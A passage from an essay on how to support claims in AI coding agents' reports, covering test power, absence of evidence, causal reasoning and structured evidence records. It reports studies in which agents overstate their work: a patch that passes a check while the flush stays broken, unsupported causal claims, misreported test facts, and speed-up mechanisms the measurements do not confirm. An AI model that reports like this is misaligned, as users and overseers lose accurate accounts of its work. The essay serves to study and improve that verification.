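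Thirteen passing tests that all depend on the same network connection are therefore closer to one trial than to thirteen. Repeated runs can also share a cause. If a regression appears only when an outside service is slow, which happens one day in five, ten runs on ten separate days have about a 10.7 percent chance of missing it. Ten runs on one afternoon have an 80 percent chance, the same as a single run. The team that collected the Java data rebooted the machine between runs to keep them separate, but an agent that repeats a command in a loop does not isolate its runs this way.

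The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone would notice a failure. Trials on inputs that the agent made up may not resemble real use.

### What an empty search leaves

A reader usually wants to know how likely a fault is now that the search has found nothing. That depends on how likely it was beforehand. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of a fault and $p$ the power of the search, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives

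$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p) + (1-\pi)}$$

With a 10 percent prior and a search that finds 60 percent of faults, the probability that a change is faulty after an empty search is $0.04/0.94$, or about 4.3 percent. Out of 1,000 such changes, 100 have a fault. The search finds 60 of those and misses 40, so 40 of the 940 changes with an empty search are faulty.

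| Power of the search | Fault remains, 10% prior | Fault remains, 50% prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.5% | 48.7% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

A second, independent search with 60 percent power would reduce the 4.3 percent to 1.7 percent, but rerunning the same deterministic tests would not change it.

Both the prior and the tests' power are hard to know. A prior of ten percent may be too low, given how often Qi and colleagues found unmentioned changes of behaviour, though not every such change is a fault. Developers can estimate power by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the tests catch, a technique called mutation testing. The estimate will be too high if real faults are subtler than the planted ones.

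### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

These calculations conflict with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Cook (2011) argues in a blog post that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though not proof. Nobody has seen a dodo in three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct. Such evidence can still mislead. Scientists believed the coelacanth, a fish known only from fossils, had been extinct for 65 million years, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

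The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan using the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Let $h$ be a hypothesis and $e$ the discovery of some evidence for it. Then

$$P(e \mid h) > P(e \mid \neg h) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(\neg e \mid h) < P(\neg e \mid \neg h)$$

This is true because each probability on the right is 1 minus the corresponding one on the left. So if finding something would support a hypothesis, looking and not finding it must count against the hypothesis to some degree. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence. His main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. If an expedition had one chance in 1,000 of finding such a fossil, coming back without one would hardly change the odds.

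Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the mathematics but finds it odd that statisticians would wear a T-shirt with a slogan that is literally false. He suggests the slogan means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. If an expedition finds a fossil of the form it is looking for, the form existed, however likely anyone thought the find was. If the expedition finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on $P(\neg e \mid h)$, the chance of missing a form that did exist. Scientists can reasonably disagree about that number, because it depends on where the animals lived and how often they fossilized. They would agree that finding nothing is evidence against the form's existence, but could not settle whether it never existed or they hadn't looked hard enough.

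Strevens's reading fits agents' reports well. One failing input shows that something broke, but the weight of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the reader thinks it was to find a fault. He also says that objectivity comes in degrees, and software has an advantage here because developers can plant faults and measure how often their tests catch them. He sets aside an expedition whose truck broke down on the way, because it provides no evidence at all. Neither does a test program that crashes before it reaches the test.

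Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to judging an absence of evidence solely by how likely the evidence was to be found. Geologists and others who study the distant past use absences even when that likelihood was low. Brewer thinks this is justified because an absence gives researchers a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. That may be a good reason to investigate why a search found nothing, but it gives a reader little reason to accept the claim "nothing broke".

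Some automated fact-checkers apply the slogan as a strict rule. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model check claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. The checker labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". They instructed it to always answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence didn't address a claim. If it answered "refuted" but its explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", a program changed the label. The program changed 2.3 percent of the "refuted" verdicts.

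In GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 percent of claims were supported, 30.5 percent had insufficient evidence and 1.2 percent were refuted. Only contradicted claims count as refuted, so false claims that Wikipedia does not address fall within the 30.5 percent. A human annotator agreed least often with the "refuted" verdicts (27 of 33 for Wikipedia and 7 of 10 for the other websites). Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to disagreement over whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just did not mention it.

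The rule is sensible for most facts, because an encyclopedia article leaves out most of what is true about its subject. It is too strict when an article would almost certainly have mentioned the fact. If 99 percent of Nobel laureates' articles mention the prize, an article is about 100 times as likely not to mention it if the person never won than if they did. But language models often mistake a partial list for a complete one, as Min and colleagues found with CROWN-QA, so a strict rule may be safer for an automated checker.

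The rule doesn't work for negative claims in agents' reports, where the only evidence is usually that a search found nothing. No document is likely to state that "no earlier work does this", so the checker would label the claim "insufficient" whether the agent had made one query or a thousand.

### How systematic reviews document a search

Medical researchers have long faced this problem in systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question and can reach wrong conclusions if the search misses some. In *PRISMA-S*, Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) provide a 16-item checklist for reporting such searches. They narrowed it down from 405 candidate items, drawn from 61 sources, through expert surveys, a conference and public comment. They say that no single database can supply a complete list of relevant studies, so the checklist asks reviewers to document the search in enough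 detail for someone else to repeat it.

The main items carry over to agents' reports fairly directly. The right-hand column below adapts them to software:

| PRISMA-S item | For "no earlier work does this" | For "nothing broke" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Every database and website searched | Every test suite run, and anything tried by hand |
| Full search strategies | The queries, copied exactly as run | The commands, copied exactly as run |
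| Limits | Restrictions on years or languages, with reasons | Skipped tests and untested platforms, with reasons |
| Dates | When each search last ran | The version of the code that each test ran on |
| Total records | Number of results from each source | Number of tests run in each suite |
| Peer review | Whether anyone else checked the search strategy | Whether anyone else checked the choice of tests |

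"I searched the literature and found nothing similar" gives almost no detail about the search. If the report lists the exact queries, a reader can see, for example, that the agent searched for "learning rate cap" but not for "step size limit", and can run the missing query.

Human reviewers often fall short of this standard. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a finding that even among reviews co-authored by librarians, only 64 percent had reproducible searches. The checklist covers how to report a search, not how to conduct one, so a reviewer can follow it fully and still run a poor search.

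None of the 16 items covers the power of the search. The closest one covers search filters, which are ready-made queries, often with published figures for how many relevant studies they find. An agent could estimate the power of its own search by checking whether the search finds papers the agent already knows about. If it finds 12 of 20 known papers on closely related methods, its power is about 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 39 to 78 percent. The known papers must come from a source other than the search, and even then the estimate is probably too high, because well-known papers tend to be easier to find.

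### A check that passes while the operation does nothing

When a report claims that "nothing broke", the search behind the claim is usually a test suite, and how well it supports the claim depends on what a pass means. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined this in 118 attempts by two small language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, to repair bugs in 31 tasks. An attempt counted as complete if the model had edited the code and declared the bug fixed, and if two named checks passed on the final version, both during the attempt and afterwards. If the test program crashed before reaching a check, Gao recorded the result as unknown. The published counts add up to 33 complete attempts. For some of these, Gao traced or altered the code to find out why the checks had passed.

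One task came from the web framework Django. Programs often hold text back and write it out in batches, and a *flush* forces out whatever is waiting. Django wraps the output stream in an object of its own, and calling flush on this wrapper did nothing. The official check for the repair works like this:

1. It writes "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. It calls flush on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK".
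4. It checks whether the underlying stream has received a flush at any point.

Qwen's patch made every *write* flush the underlying stream and left the wrapper's own flush as useless as before. The check passes anyway, because the writes in steps 1 and 3 supply the flush that step 4 looks for. Gao confirmed this by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before calling flush:

| Version | Official check | Flushes the stream after the record is cleared | Writes to an output that can't flush |
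| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | Fails | No | Works |
| Official repair | Passes | Yes | Works |
| Devstral's patches | Pass | Yes | Work |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | Error |

The last column shows that Qwen's patch also makes Django crash when writing to output objects that accept text but have no flush operation. Django could write to these objects before the patch. The patch still passed all the additional official checks that Gao had selected for the task.

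Qwen's and Devstral's patches get the same results on the selected check, so neither a reader nor a program can tell from those results alone which patch works. Repeating the check doesn't help. After 300 passes, the rule of three would put the check's failure rate below about 1 percent, even though the flush itself fails every time.

To catch a fault, a test has to run the faulty code and detect that something is wrong. If a suite runs the faulty code in 75 percent of cases and detects the fault in 80 percent of those, its power is 60 percent. The flush check runs the faulty operation but doesn't detect that it has no effect. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, measures only the first step, so it can make a suite look more powerful than it is.

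The check has a similar weakness with the official repair. When Gao removed step 2, the repaired code still passed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it. Keeping the wrapper in memory prevented that flush, and the repaired code then failed the check with direct writes to the stream and no call to flush.

How often this happens is unknown. The flush case involves one bug and one patch, because both of Qwen's attempts produced identical code. Gao chose tasks where such mechanisms were likely and designed many of the follow-up tests after seeing the code.

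More tests often help. In another Django task, Qwen repaired one kind of sorting and passed all six final checks, but broke the sorting of related records. Django's existing tests for that feature catch the error, but they weren't among the six. In the flush case, only a test that Gao wrote for the purpose revealed the crash.

Agents can also overstate what a correct test result means. In a separate experiment, Gao had models interpret records of checks. All 122 usable responses gave the right verdict on the check, but 16 misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the records covered.

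Passing tests show that particular checks passed on a particular version of the code, which makes the faults those checks can detect less likely. To conclude that "nothing broke", a reader must also assume that every behaviour anyone relies on has a test that would fail if it broke. In the flush case, that assumption was false for both the wrapper's flush and the outputs that can't flush. An agent in that position could have written, "The selected Django checks pass; I did not test outputs that lack a flush operation."

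## Causal claims such as "the bug stems from the optimizer change"

When something does break, a report usually names a cause. The invented report has the sentence "the optimizer change caused the bug", where the bug is the loss spike in the new run with seed 5. This means that the run spiked with the new optimizer, and that the same run would not have spiked with the old one. Let $x$ be 1 with the change and 0 without it, and let $e$ stand for everything else about the run, such as the data, the seed and the other settings. The claim is then

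$$\text{spike}(1, e) = \text{yes} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{spike}(0, e) = \text{no}$$

This definition is *counterfactual* because its second half describes something that didn't happen. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, applies it to debugging and notes that electricity would then count as a cause of every failure, because no program fails without it. Zeller therefore compares the actual case with the closest possible world in which the failure does not occur. A world without electricity is too different from ours to qualify, but a world with one setting changed back is very close.

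### Two runs that differ in one respect

Suppose the agent cites the diff, which shows the new optimizer, and the log of the run that spiked, which shows the loss jumping at step 3,100. Both files would look the same if the batch of data at step 3,100 were corrupt and made the loss jump under any optimizer. In that case the claim would be false, so the diff and the log do not entail it.

What they lack is the outcome without the change. The smallest pointer that supplies it is a pair of runs that differ only in the change, one with the bug and one without. Zeller ranks four ways of reasoning about programs by the runs they use, and only the last can establish a cause. The examples here are from the invented case:

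| Reasoning | Runs it uses | What it finds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | None | Errors | Reading the diff and noticing a setting that breaks a rule |
| Observation | One | Facts | The loss jumped at step 3,100 |
| Induction | Several existing runs | Anomalies | Only one of the ten runs spiked |
| Experimentation | New runs, made to test a hypothesis | Causes | Repeating the run with only the optimizer changed back |

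Programmers often skip the second run, and sometimes they are right to. If an edit deletes the definition of `batch_size` and the program stops with the error "batch_size is not defined", the reader can tell from the rules of the programming language that restoring the line would remove that error. This step meets the standard proposed earlier for bridging premises, because a competent reader couldn't reasonably doubt it. A loss spike does need the second run, because nobody can predict from the code whether a given training run will spike.

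The invented agent's two runs with seed 5 differ in both learning rate and optimizer, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Chance could also explain the result, because only one of the ten runs had a spike. If spikes occur at random, regardless of the edit, that run had a 50% chance of being one of the five new ones. The agent could rule out chance by repeating both seed-5 runs several times.

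Even a perfect pair of runs would explain only the spike with seed 5. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes *actual causality*, which concerns a particular event, from *type causality*, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". "The new optimizer causes loss spikes" is a claim of type causality, so supporting it requires spike rates over many runs with each optimizer.

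### Searching for the change to undo

Often nobody knows which change to undo. Suppose version 0 of a program passes a test and version 64, which is 64 commits later, fails it. *Bisection* searches for the commit that broke the test:

1. Test version 32.
2. If it fails, the culprit is among commits 1 to 32. If it passes, the culprit is among commits 33 to 64.
3. Test the version in the middle of the remaining range, and repeat until one commit is left.

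Each test halves the number of candidates, so 64 commits need six tests. The search ends with two neighbouring versions, one that passes and one that fails, and their test runs are the pair needed to support a causal claim.

This only works if every test result is right. If each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all six are right with probability $0.95^6$, or about 74 percent. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to about 96 percent, if the errors are independent.

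Intermittent bugs are harder to bisect. As with a flaky test, it takes 21 clean runs to rule out a bug that appears in 20 percent of runs with under a 1 percent risk of a miss. The next table assumes that good versions never fail, that runs are independent and that the culprit is equally likely to be any of the 64 commits. On average, half of the six tested versions then contain the bug. If $m$ is the chance of missing it in one of them, the search is right with probability $(1 - m/2)^6$:

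| Runs before calling a version good | Chance of missing the bug in a bad version | Chance that bisection finds the right commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 11% | 72% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 97% |

So an agent that runs each version once will nearly always blame the wrong commit, and its report will look the same as a correct one. Detecting the mistake takes fairly few extra runs, though. If the agent wrongly clears a bad version during bisection and makes no other mistake, it will blame the next commit. The version just before the blamed commit therefore contains the bug, and running it 21 more times will almost certainly reveal it.

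### A bug that needs two changes

Bisection also assumes that a single commit is responsible. Suppose now that training used to begin with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. One commit replaces the optimizer and another removes the warm-up. The agent runs all four combinations:

| | Warm-up kept | Warm-up removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old optimizer | No spike | No spike |
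| New optimizer | No spike | Spike |

The spike occurs only when the new optimizer is used without the warm-up. Bisection identifies whichever change was committed later, because the spike first appears there, even though the final code is the same in either order. By the counterfactual definition, "the optimizer change caused the bug" and "removing the warm-up caused the bug" are both true, since undoing either change removes the spike. If a report gives only one of these causes, the user may not realize that they could keep the new optimizer and restore the warm-up.

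*Delta debugging* can find both. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, start with a version that works and a set of changes that together make it fail:

1. Split the changes into two halves and test the working version with each half alone.
2. If one half makes it fail, discard the other half and start again.
3. If neither does, split the changes into smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test all the changes except that group. Whenever a test fails, keep only the changes in that test.
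4. Stop when every group is a single change and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose there are eight changes, of which change 3 replaces the optimizer and change 6 removes the warm-up:

| Test | Changes applied | Result | Changes still under suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No spike | All eight |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No spike | All eight |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Spike | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
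| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No spike | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Spike | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 6 | No spike | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | Spike | 3, 5, 6 |
| 8 | 3, 6 | Spike | 3, 6 |

The search skips any set of changes contained in a set that has already passed. Without that shortcut, it takes 16 tests. Bisection would need three tests and would attribute the failure to change 6 alone.

Cleve and Zeller call the result *1-minimal*, meaning that leaving out any single change makes the failure disappear. The failure might still occur with several changes left out at once, and ruling that out could require testing every subset.

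In the worst case, the method needs $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ changes. Cleve and Zeller applied it to an update of the debugger GDB with 8,721 separate text changes, which could have taken about 76 million tests. Most combinations of changes did not produce a usable program, so those tests neither passed nor failed. The search still found the one responsible change after 470 tests, and after 97 when they grouped the changes by the function they belonged to.

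### Undoing part of an edit

One edit can contain several changes too. Gao gives an example from pytest, a program that runs tests for Python code. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B was supposed to fix a bug in how pytest reports a file's mode. In a neighbouring function, it changed the handling of the mode and deleted the line that returned the function's result. Pytest then crashed on startup, before running any tests.

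Gao undid each part of the edit separately and ran the same four checks each time, one for the reported bug and three for behaviour that already worked:

| | Mode handling as before | Mode handling changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return line kept | Bug check fails, other three pass | Bug check fails, other three pass |
| Return line deleted | Crash before any test | Crash before any test |

The deleted line caused the crash, however the code handled the mode. Changing the mode handling also did not fix the bug that the crash had hidden. Gao limits the causal claim to this piece of code and to what pytest executes at startup, which is all the runs cover.

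Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a cause without isolating it. A desktop app played no sound. Its code passed the audio through several processing components, the last of which turned it into a stream for the player. A delegated assessment suggested that this last component might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the agent stated as fact that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data".

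The agent's replacement code compiled, but that doesn't show whether the sound worked. Bypassing the whole chain of components later restored the sound, but this removed several components at once, so any of them could have been at fault. To support its claim, the agent would have had to replace only the last component and keep the rest of the chain. Unsupported causal claims like this one make up 25 of the 339 claims (7.4 percent) that Yang and colleagues classified. All 339 come from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents' causal claims are wrong.

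### When either change would have been enough

Suppose the four training runs had come out differently:

| | Warm-up kept | Warm-up removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old optimizer | No spike | Spike |
| New optimizer | Spike | Spike |

Now either change alone is enough to cause the spike, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Undoing one change leaves the spike in place, so neither passes the counterfactual test, although the spike is clearly related to them. Bisection identifies whichever change came first. Delta debugging also identifies only one of the two, and a user who undoes that change will still see a spike.

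In *pre-emption*, one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced later. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. In training, suppose the new optimizer uses up the machine's memory and the run crashes at step 3,100. The disk was also filling up and would have stopped the run at step 3,400. The run would still have crashed with the old optimizer, at step 3,400, but the new optimizer clearly caused the crash that happened.

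Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause to handle such cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It needs a model $M$, a list of variables with equations for how they affect each other, and a context $\vec{u}$, the circumstances that the model takes as given. A setting $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ of one or more variables is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if

1. $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ both happened;
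2. there is a set of variables $\vec{W}$, with actual values $\vec{w}$, and an alternative setting $\vec{x}'$ such that

$$[\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}',\; \vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}]\; \neg\varphi \;\text{ is true in }\; (M, \vec{u})$$

3. no smaller part of $\vec{X}$ satisfies the first two conditions.

The formula means that if someone changes $\vec{X}$ to $\vec{x}'$ while holding $\vec{W}$ at its actual values, the outcome no longer happens. When $\vec{W}$ is empty, this is the ordinary counterfactual test.

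The definition settles the case of the two crashes. The disk did not in fact stop the run, so the test may hold "the disk stops the run" fixed at "no". Reverting the optimizer change then prevents the crash, so the change is a cause. The filling disk is not a cause, because the run would still have run out of memory if space had been freed. This result requires the causal model to have a variable for what actually stopped the run, so the log must record it. An agent can often avoid the problem by describing the failure more exactly. If the failure is described as "the run crashed at step 3,100 for lack of memory", the optimizer change passes the ordinary test, because that crash would not have occurred with the old optimizer.

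Overdetermination is more disputed. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, each of the two changes is a cause of the spike. Under the 2015 version, only the pair is a cause and each change is "part of a cause", because the test can't assume that the warm-up was kept when it was in fact removed. The 2015 version's answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model has variables for whether the spike came from the optimizer alone, the warm-up alone or both together, each change is a cause. If it has a variable only for whether the missing warm-up acted alone, the optimizer is the only cause. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the choice of variables expresses what the modeller cares about, and admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

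Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in this tradition break a basic constraint on how to treat such cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several newer accounts, including one by Sander Beckers that defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In its simplest form, this definition makes each change a cause, since each is sufficient by itself.

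Halpern discusses a further difficulty through a story about a bodyguard, a poisoner and an antidote. In a software version, an agent adds a routine that frees memory. Because the routine is there, a scheduler doubles the size of each batch of data, and the run finishes. If the batch size is held at its doubled value and the routine is removed, the run crashes, so the routine is a cause of the run finishing under all three versions of the definition. But without the routine, the scheduler would have left the batch size alone and the run would have finished anyway, so it would be misleading to report that "the new routine prevented a crash". Halpern suggests that such cases can be handled by judging which alternatives are normal, but this brings back some of the judgment that the definition was meant to replace.

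An agent can avoid most of this dispute in its report. The definitions differ only in which change counts as a "cause", and what happened in the four runs is the same under all of them. The sentence "either change alone produces the spike, so you have to undo both" gives the reader everything needed to fix the spike.

### Trigger, mechanism and fault

"The bug stems from the optimizer change" also doesn't specify what sort of cause the agent means. Zeller divides a failure into four steps. A programmer puts a defect in the code, some input makes the program execute it, the program's state becomes wrong (an "infection"), and the wrong state produces a visible failure. A defect can go unnoticed for years if no input triggers it or if later steps correct the wrong state.

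Suppose the code that loads the training data has always let one corrupt batch through. The old optimizer limited the damage, but the new one takes a huge step and the loss jumps. Bisection blames the optimizer commit, and going back to the old optimizer does stop the spike. The optimizer change is the *trigger*, the condition that brought the problem out. The *fault* is in the loading code. The *mechanism* is the chain of events between them, from the corrupt batch through the oversized step to the spike. Each needs different evidence:

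| | What the agent might write | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | "This run spikes with the new optimizer and not with the old one" | Two runs that differ only in the optimizer |
| Mechanism | "One oversized step made the loss jump" | The recorded step sizes, and a run that limits only that step |
| Fault | "The loading code should have rejected the batch" | A rule for what the code must reject, and the line that breaks it |

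A fault is a deviation from what the code should do, so an experiment alone cannot find it. Zeller writes that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises". If nobody decided whether the loading code or the optimizer should handle corrupt batches, the four runs will show how to stop the spike but not which code is wrong.

### Faster for the stated reason?

A claim about speed often includes a claim about the cause. An agent may write that a program is faster "because it now reads the file once". Timing the program can show how much faster it is, but not whether that is the reason.

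Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, checked such causal claims by recording what the operating system did. They collected 1,343 pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make Python software faster or less demanding. The agent supported its claim by reasoning alone in 500 and gave no evidence in another 269 (together 57.3 percent). It cited a benchmark in only 221, and in 189 it named no mechanism.

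Each mechanism should leave a trace. A program that stops rereading a file makes fewer read requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program with less locking spends less time waiting for locks. Sehgal and colleagues wrote down the expected signals for each mechanism before measuring anything, then tested the pull requests as follows:

1. An AI agent sets up the code from before and after the change and writes a task that runs the changed lines. It never sees the description of the pull request, so the claim can't influence the choice of task.
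2. A separate program checks that the task runs on both versions and covers enough of the changed lines.
3. The old version, the new version and the old version again take turns on the same machine. Comparing the old version with itself shows how much the machine varies.
4. The new version counts as faster if its median time is at least 5 percent lower and all its runs beat all the old ones. A signal counts as present if it moves at least 10 percent in the expected direction, again without overlap.

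The agent produced a usable task for 91 of the first 150 pull requests, and 82 remained after further exclusions:

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal of the claimed mechanism present | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Signal absent | 4 | 25 | 19 | 48 |
| *Total* | *32* | *28* | *22* | *82* |

When a change made the code faster, the expected signal was nearly always present. This supports the stated reasons less than it seems to, because for many mechanisms a drop in the number of processor instructions was enough to count as the signal, and almost any speed-up reduces that number. Among the faster changes, the instruction count fell for 88 percent of the mechanisms that agents had claimed, but also for 77 percent of those they had not. Kernel signals distinguish claimed from unclaimed mechanisms better (49 percent against 29), but only 14 of the 28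 faster changes show the claimed mechanism on those signals alone.

One of the changes was faster for a reason other than the one claimed. GitHub Copilot edited the photo program iPhotron and claimed that it had removed a slow way of paging through a database and that the program now loaded images only when needed. The test task's running time fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the new version made 3.5 times as many requests to the kernel and read 2.5 times as much data. It also ran 32 threads (parallel strands of work) instead of 19, which may explain the speedup, though nobody tested that. In another pull request, Copilot claimed that the machine-learning tool MLflow would now transfer files in larger pieces. Read requests fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and the task took 18 percent less time.

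Sehgal and colleagues call their shares preliminary. Up to 15 of the 82 pull requests come from one project, and the researchers measured each pull request only once, on one machine. An absent signal may only mean that the task never created the conditions in which the mechanism matters, such as a repeated request that a cache could answer. The agent wrote the tasks without seeing the claim, so it may also have tested a different part of a large change. Claude models did all the labelling and wrote the tasks, and Claude Code was one of the agents under study. A planned human check of 300 pull requests had not taken place. In 42 of the 82 cases, the program's output also changed, so the two versions weren't always doing the same job.

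They also describe a signal as consistent with the claimed mechanism, not as proof of it. The old and new versions differ by the whole pull request, not just the mechanism. Proof would require a third version that keeps the rest of the change but undoes the mechanism.

### Agents that find the right cause by the wrong route

Similar problems arise when AI agents diagnose failures in large online services. These services often consist of dozens of small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can show up as errors in another several calls away. Earlier benchmarks scored only whether the agent identified the faulty program. Several from 2025 and 2026 also score its account of how the fault spread, because an agent can guess the right program without understanding the failure.

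Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, ran ten combinations of agent and language model on 500 failures each. The failures come from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which created 1,430 of them by deliberately planting faults, so the true cause is known by intervention. Lu and colleagues added the path from each fault to its symptom, as a set of links between services. They scored an agent's links $E$ against the true links $E^*$ by

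$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}$$

If the true path has three links and the agent names three, two of them correctly, the score is $4/6$, or 0.67. The table gives the score for five of the combinations, counting only the failures where the agent named the right culprit:

| Agent | Language model | Right culprit | Score for services on the path | Score for links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
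| mABC | Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenRCA | Qwen3.5-Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

No combination scored above 0.67 for links, even when its answer was right. Switching ThinkDepth.ai to the stronger model raised its accuracy by 11 points but hardly changed the quality of its explanations. Higher accuracy is therefore no reason to trust a system's causal explanations. Lu and colleagues cite a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, another such benchmark, where the scores were 76.0 percent for identifying a correct service and 61.5 percent for following a verified path.

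They also read all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses. In 54 percent of those made with Sonnet and 68 percent of those made with Qwen, the agent claimed that a fault had passed from one service to another without testing that link in the data. A prototype that adds checks against such mistakes raised accuracy on two other benchmarks by 3.5 to 35.1 points, depending on the setup.

A common mistake is to blame the step where a failure became visible. In *AgentTrace* (2026), which traces errors in systems of several AI agents, a language model was asked to name the step that caused each error. Of its 173 wrong answers, 47.4 percent named the step where the error appeared. Correct results can also have poor grounds. *DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, a study of software agents in which 0.5 to 23.2 percent of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic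 or unverified process.

Benchmarks differ in how much they require of a causal path. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) checks whether an agent's path is a possible route through a map of the system, so a plausible guess could pass. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 cases in which agents also earn credit for the key evidence their reasoning covers. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) uses fixed rules to score the investigation itself.

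In Lu and colleagues' tests, the agents had only recorded data. In Zeller's terms, they could observe and compare but not experiment, so even a perfect path would have been an inference from records. A coding agent with access to the repository can usually experiment by undoing the suspected change and rerunning the program.

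## What a valid pointer for such claims must contain

Suppose the agent does undo the optimizer change, reruns the program and then writes only, "Confirmed: the optimizer was the cause." The reader still can't see which runs it compared or what else differed between them. An experiment helps a reader only if the report points to it in enough detail to check. Aggregate, negative, causal and interpretive claims need different evidence, but one kind of pointer, an *evidence record*, can hold it for all of them. It has seven fields:

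- *Claim:* the sentence restated exactly, with every comparison and quantity spelled out.
- *Scope:* the runs, tests, versions and conditions that the claim covers.
- *Inputs:* every file the check reads, fixed by version and hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so readers can confirm that they have the same file.
- *Procedure:* the steps or program that lead from the inputs to the result.
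- *Result:* what the procedure returned when the agent ran it.
- *Assumptions:* the premises that the claim needs and the procedure doesn't check.
- *Refuted by:* an observation that would make the claim false.

The last field follows from the first, but requiring it helps catch claims that have no definite meaning yet. An agent that has written "training is now more robust", for example, will struggle to fill it in.

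The table fills in the fields for the invented training report. The negative claim is one without a complete list behind it.

| | Jointly supported | Aggregate | Negative | Causal | Interpretive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The seed-3 run used code that sets the rate to 0.0003 | Mean change in training time over five pairs is −8% | 300 inputs from real use caused no crash | With seed 5, only the new optimizer gives a spike | The new setup is the better choice for this model |
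| Scope | One run | All pairs started, seeds 1–5 | The 300 sampled inputs | Seed 5, learning rate 0.0003 | This model, runs of this length |
| Inputs | Results file, diff | Results file, list of all runs launched | New code, the 300 inputs | Two configurations, training data | The records for speed and spikes |
| Procedure | Find the run's commit, then the rate in its diff | Compute five percentages and average them | Run the program on each input | Run each configuration several times | Weigh time saved against the cost of spikes |
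| Result | Commit 7f3a, rate 0.0003 | −12, −10, −11, −9, +2; mean −8 | 0 crashes | Spike or no spike, for every run | 8% less time, one spike in five runs |
| Assumptions | The file lists the right commit | The timer was right | The program reports every crash | Nothing else differs between the configurations | A spike costs less than the time saved |
| Refuted by | A different commit or rate | An omitted pair that changes the mean | One crash | A spike with the old optimizer | Spikes that cost more than the time saved |

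### The full record for "no tests regressed"

For the 412 tests in the invented report, a full record could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | All 410 tests that passed on commit 2b90 also pass on commit 7f3a. |
| Scope | Every test that the test program finds in commit 2b90 (412 tests), on Linux, with one run of each version. |
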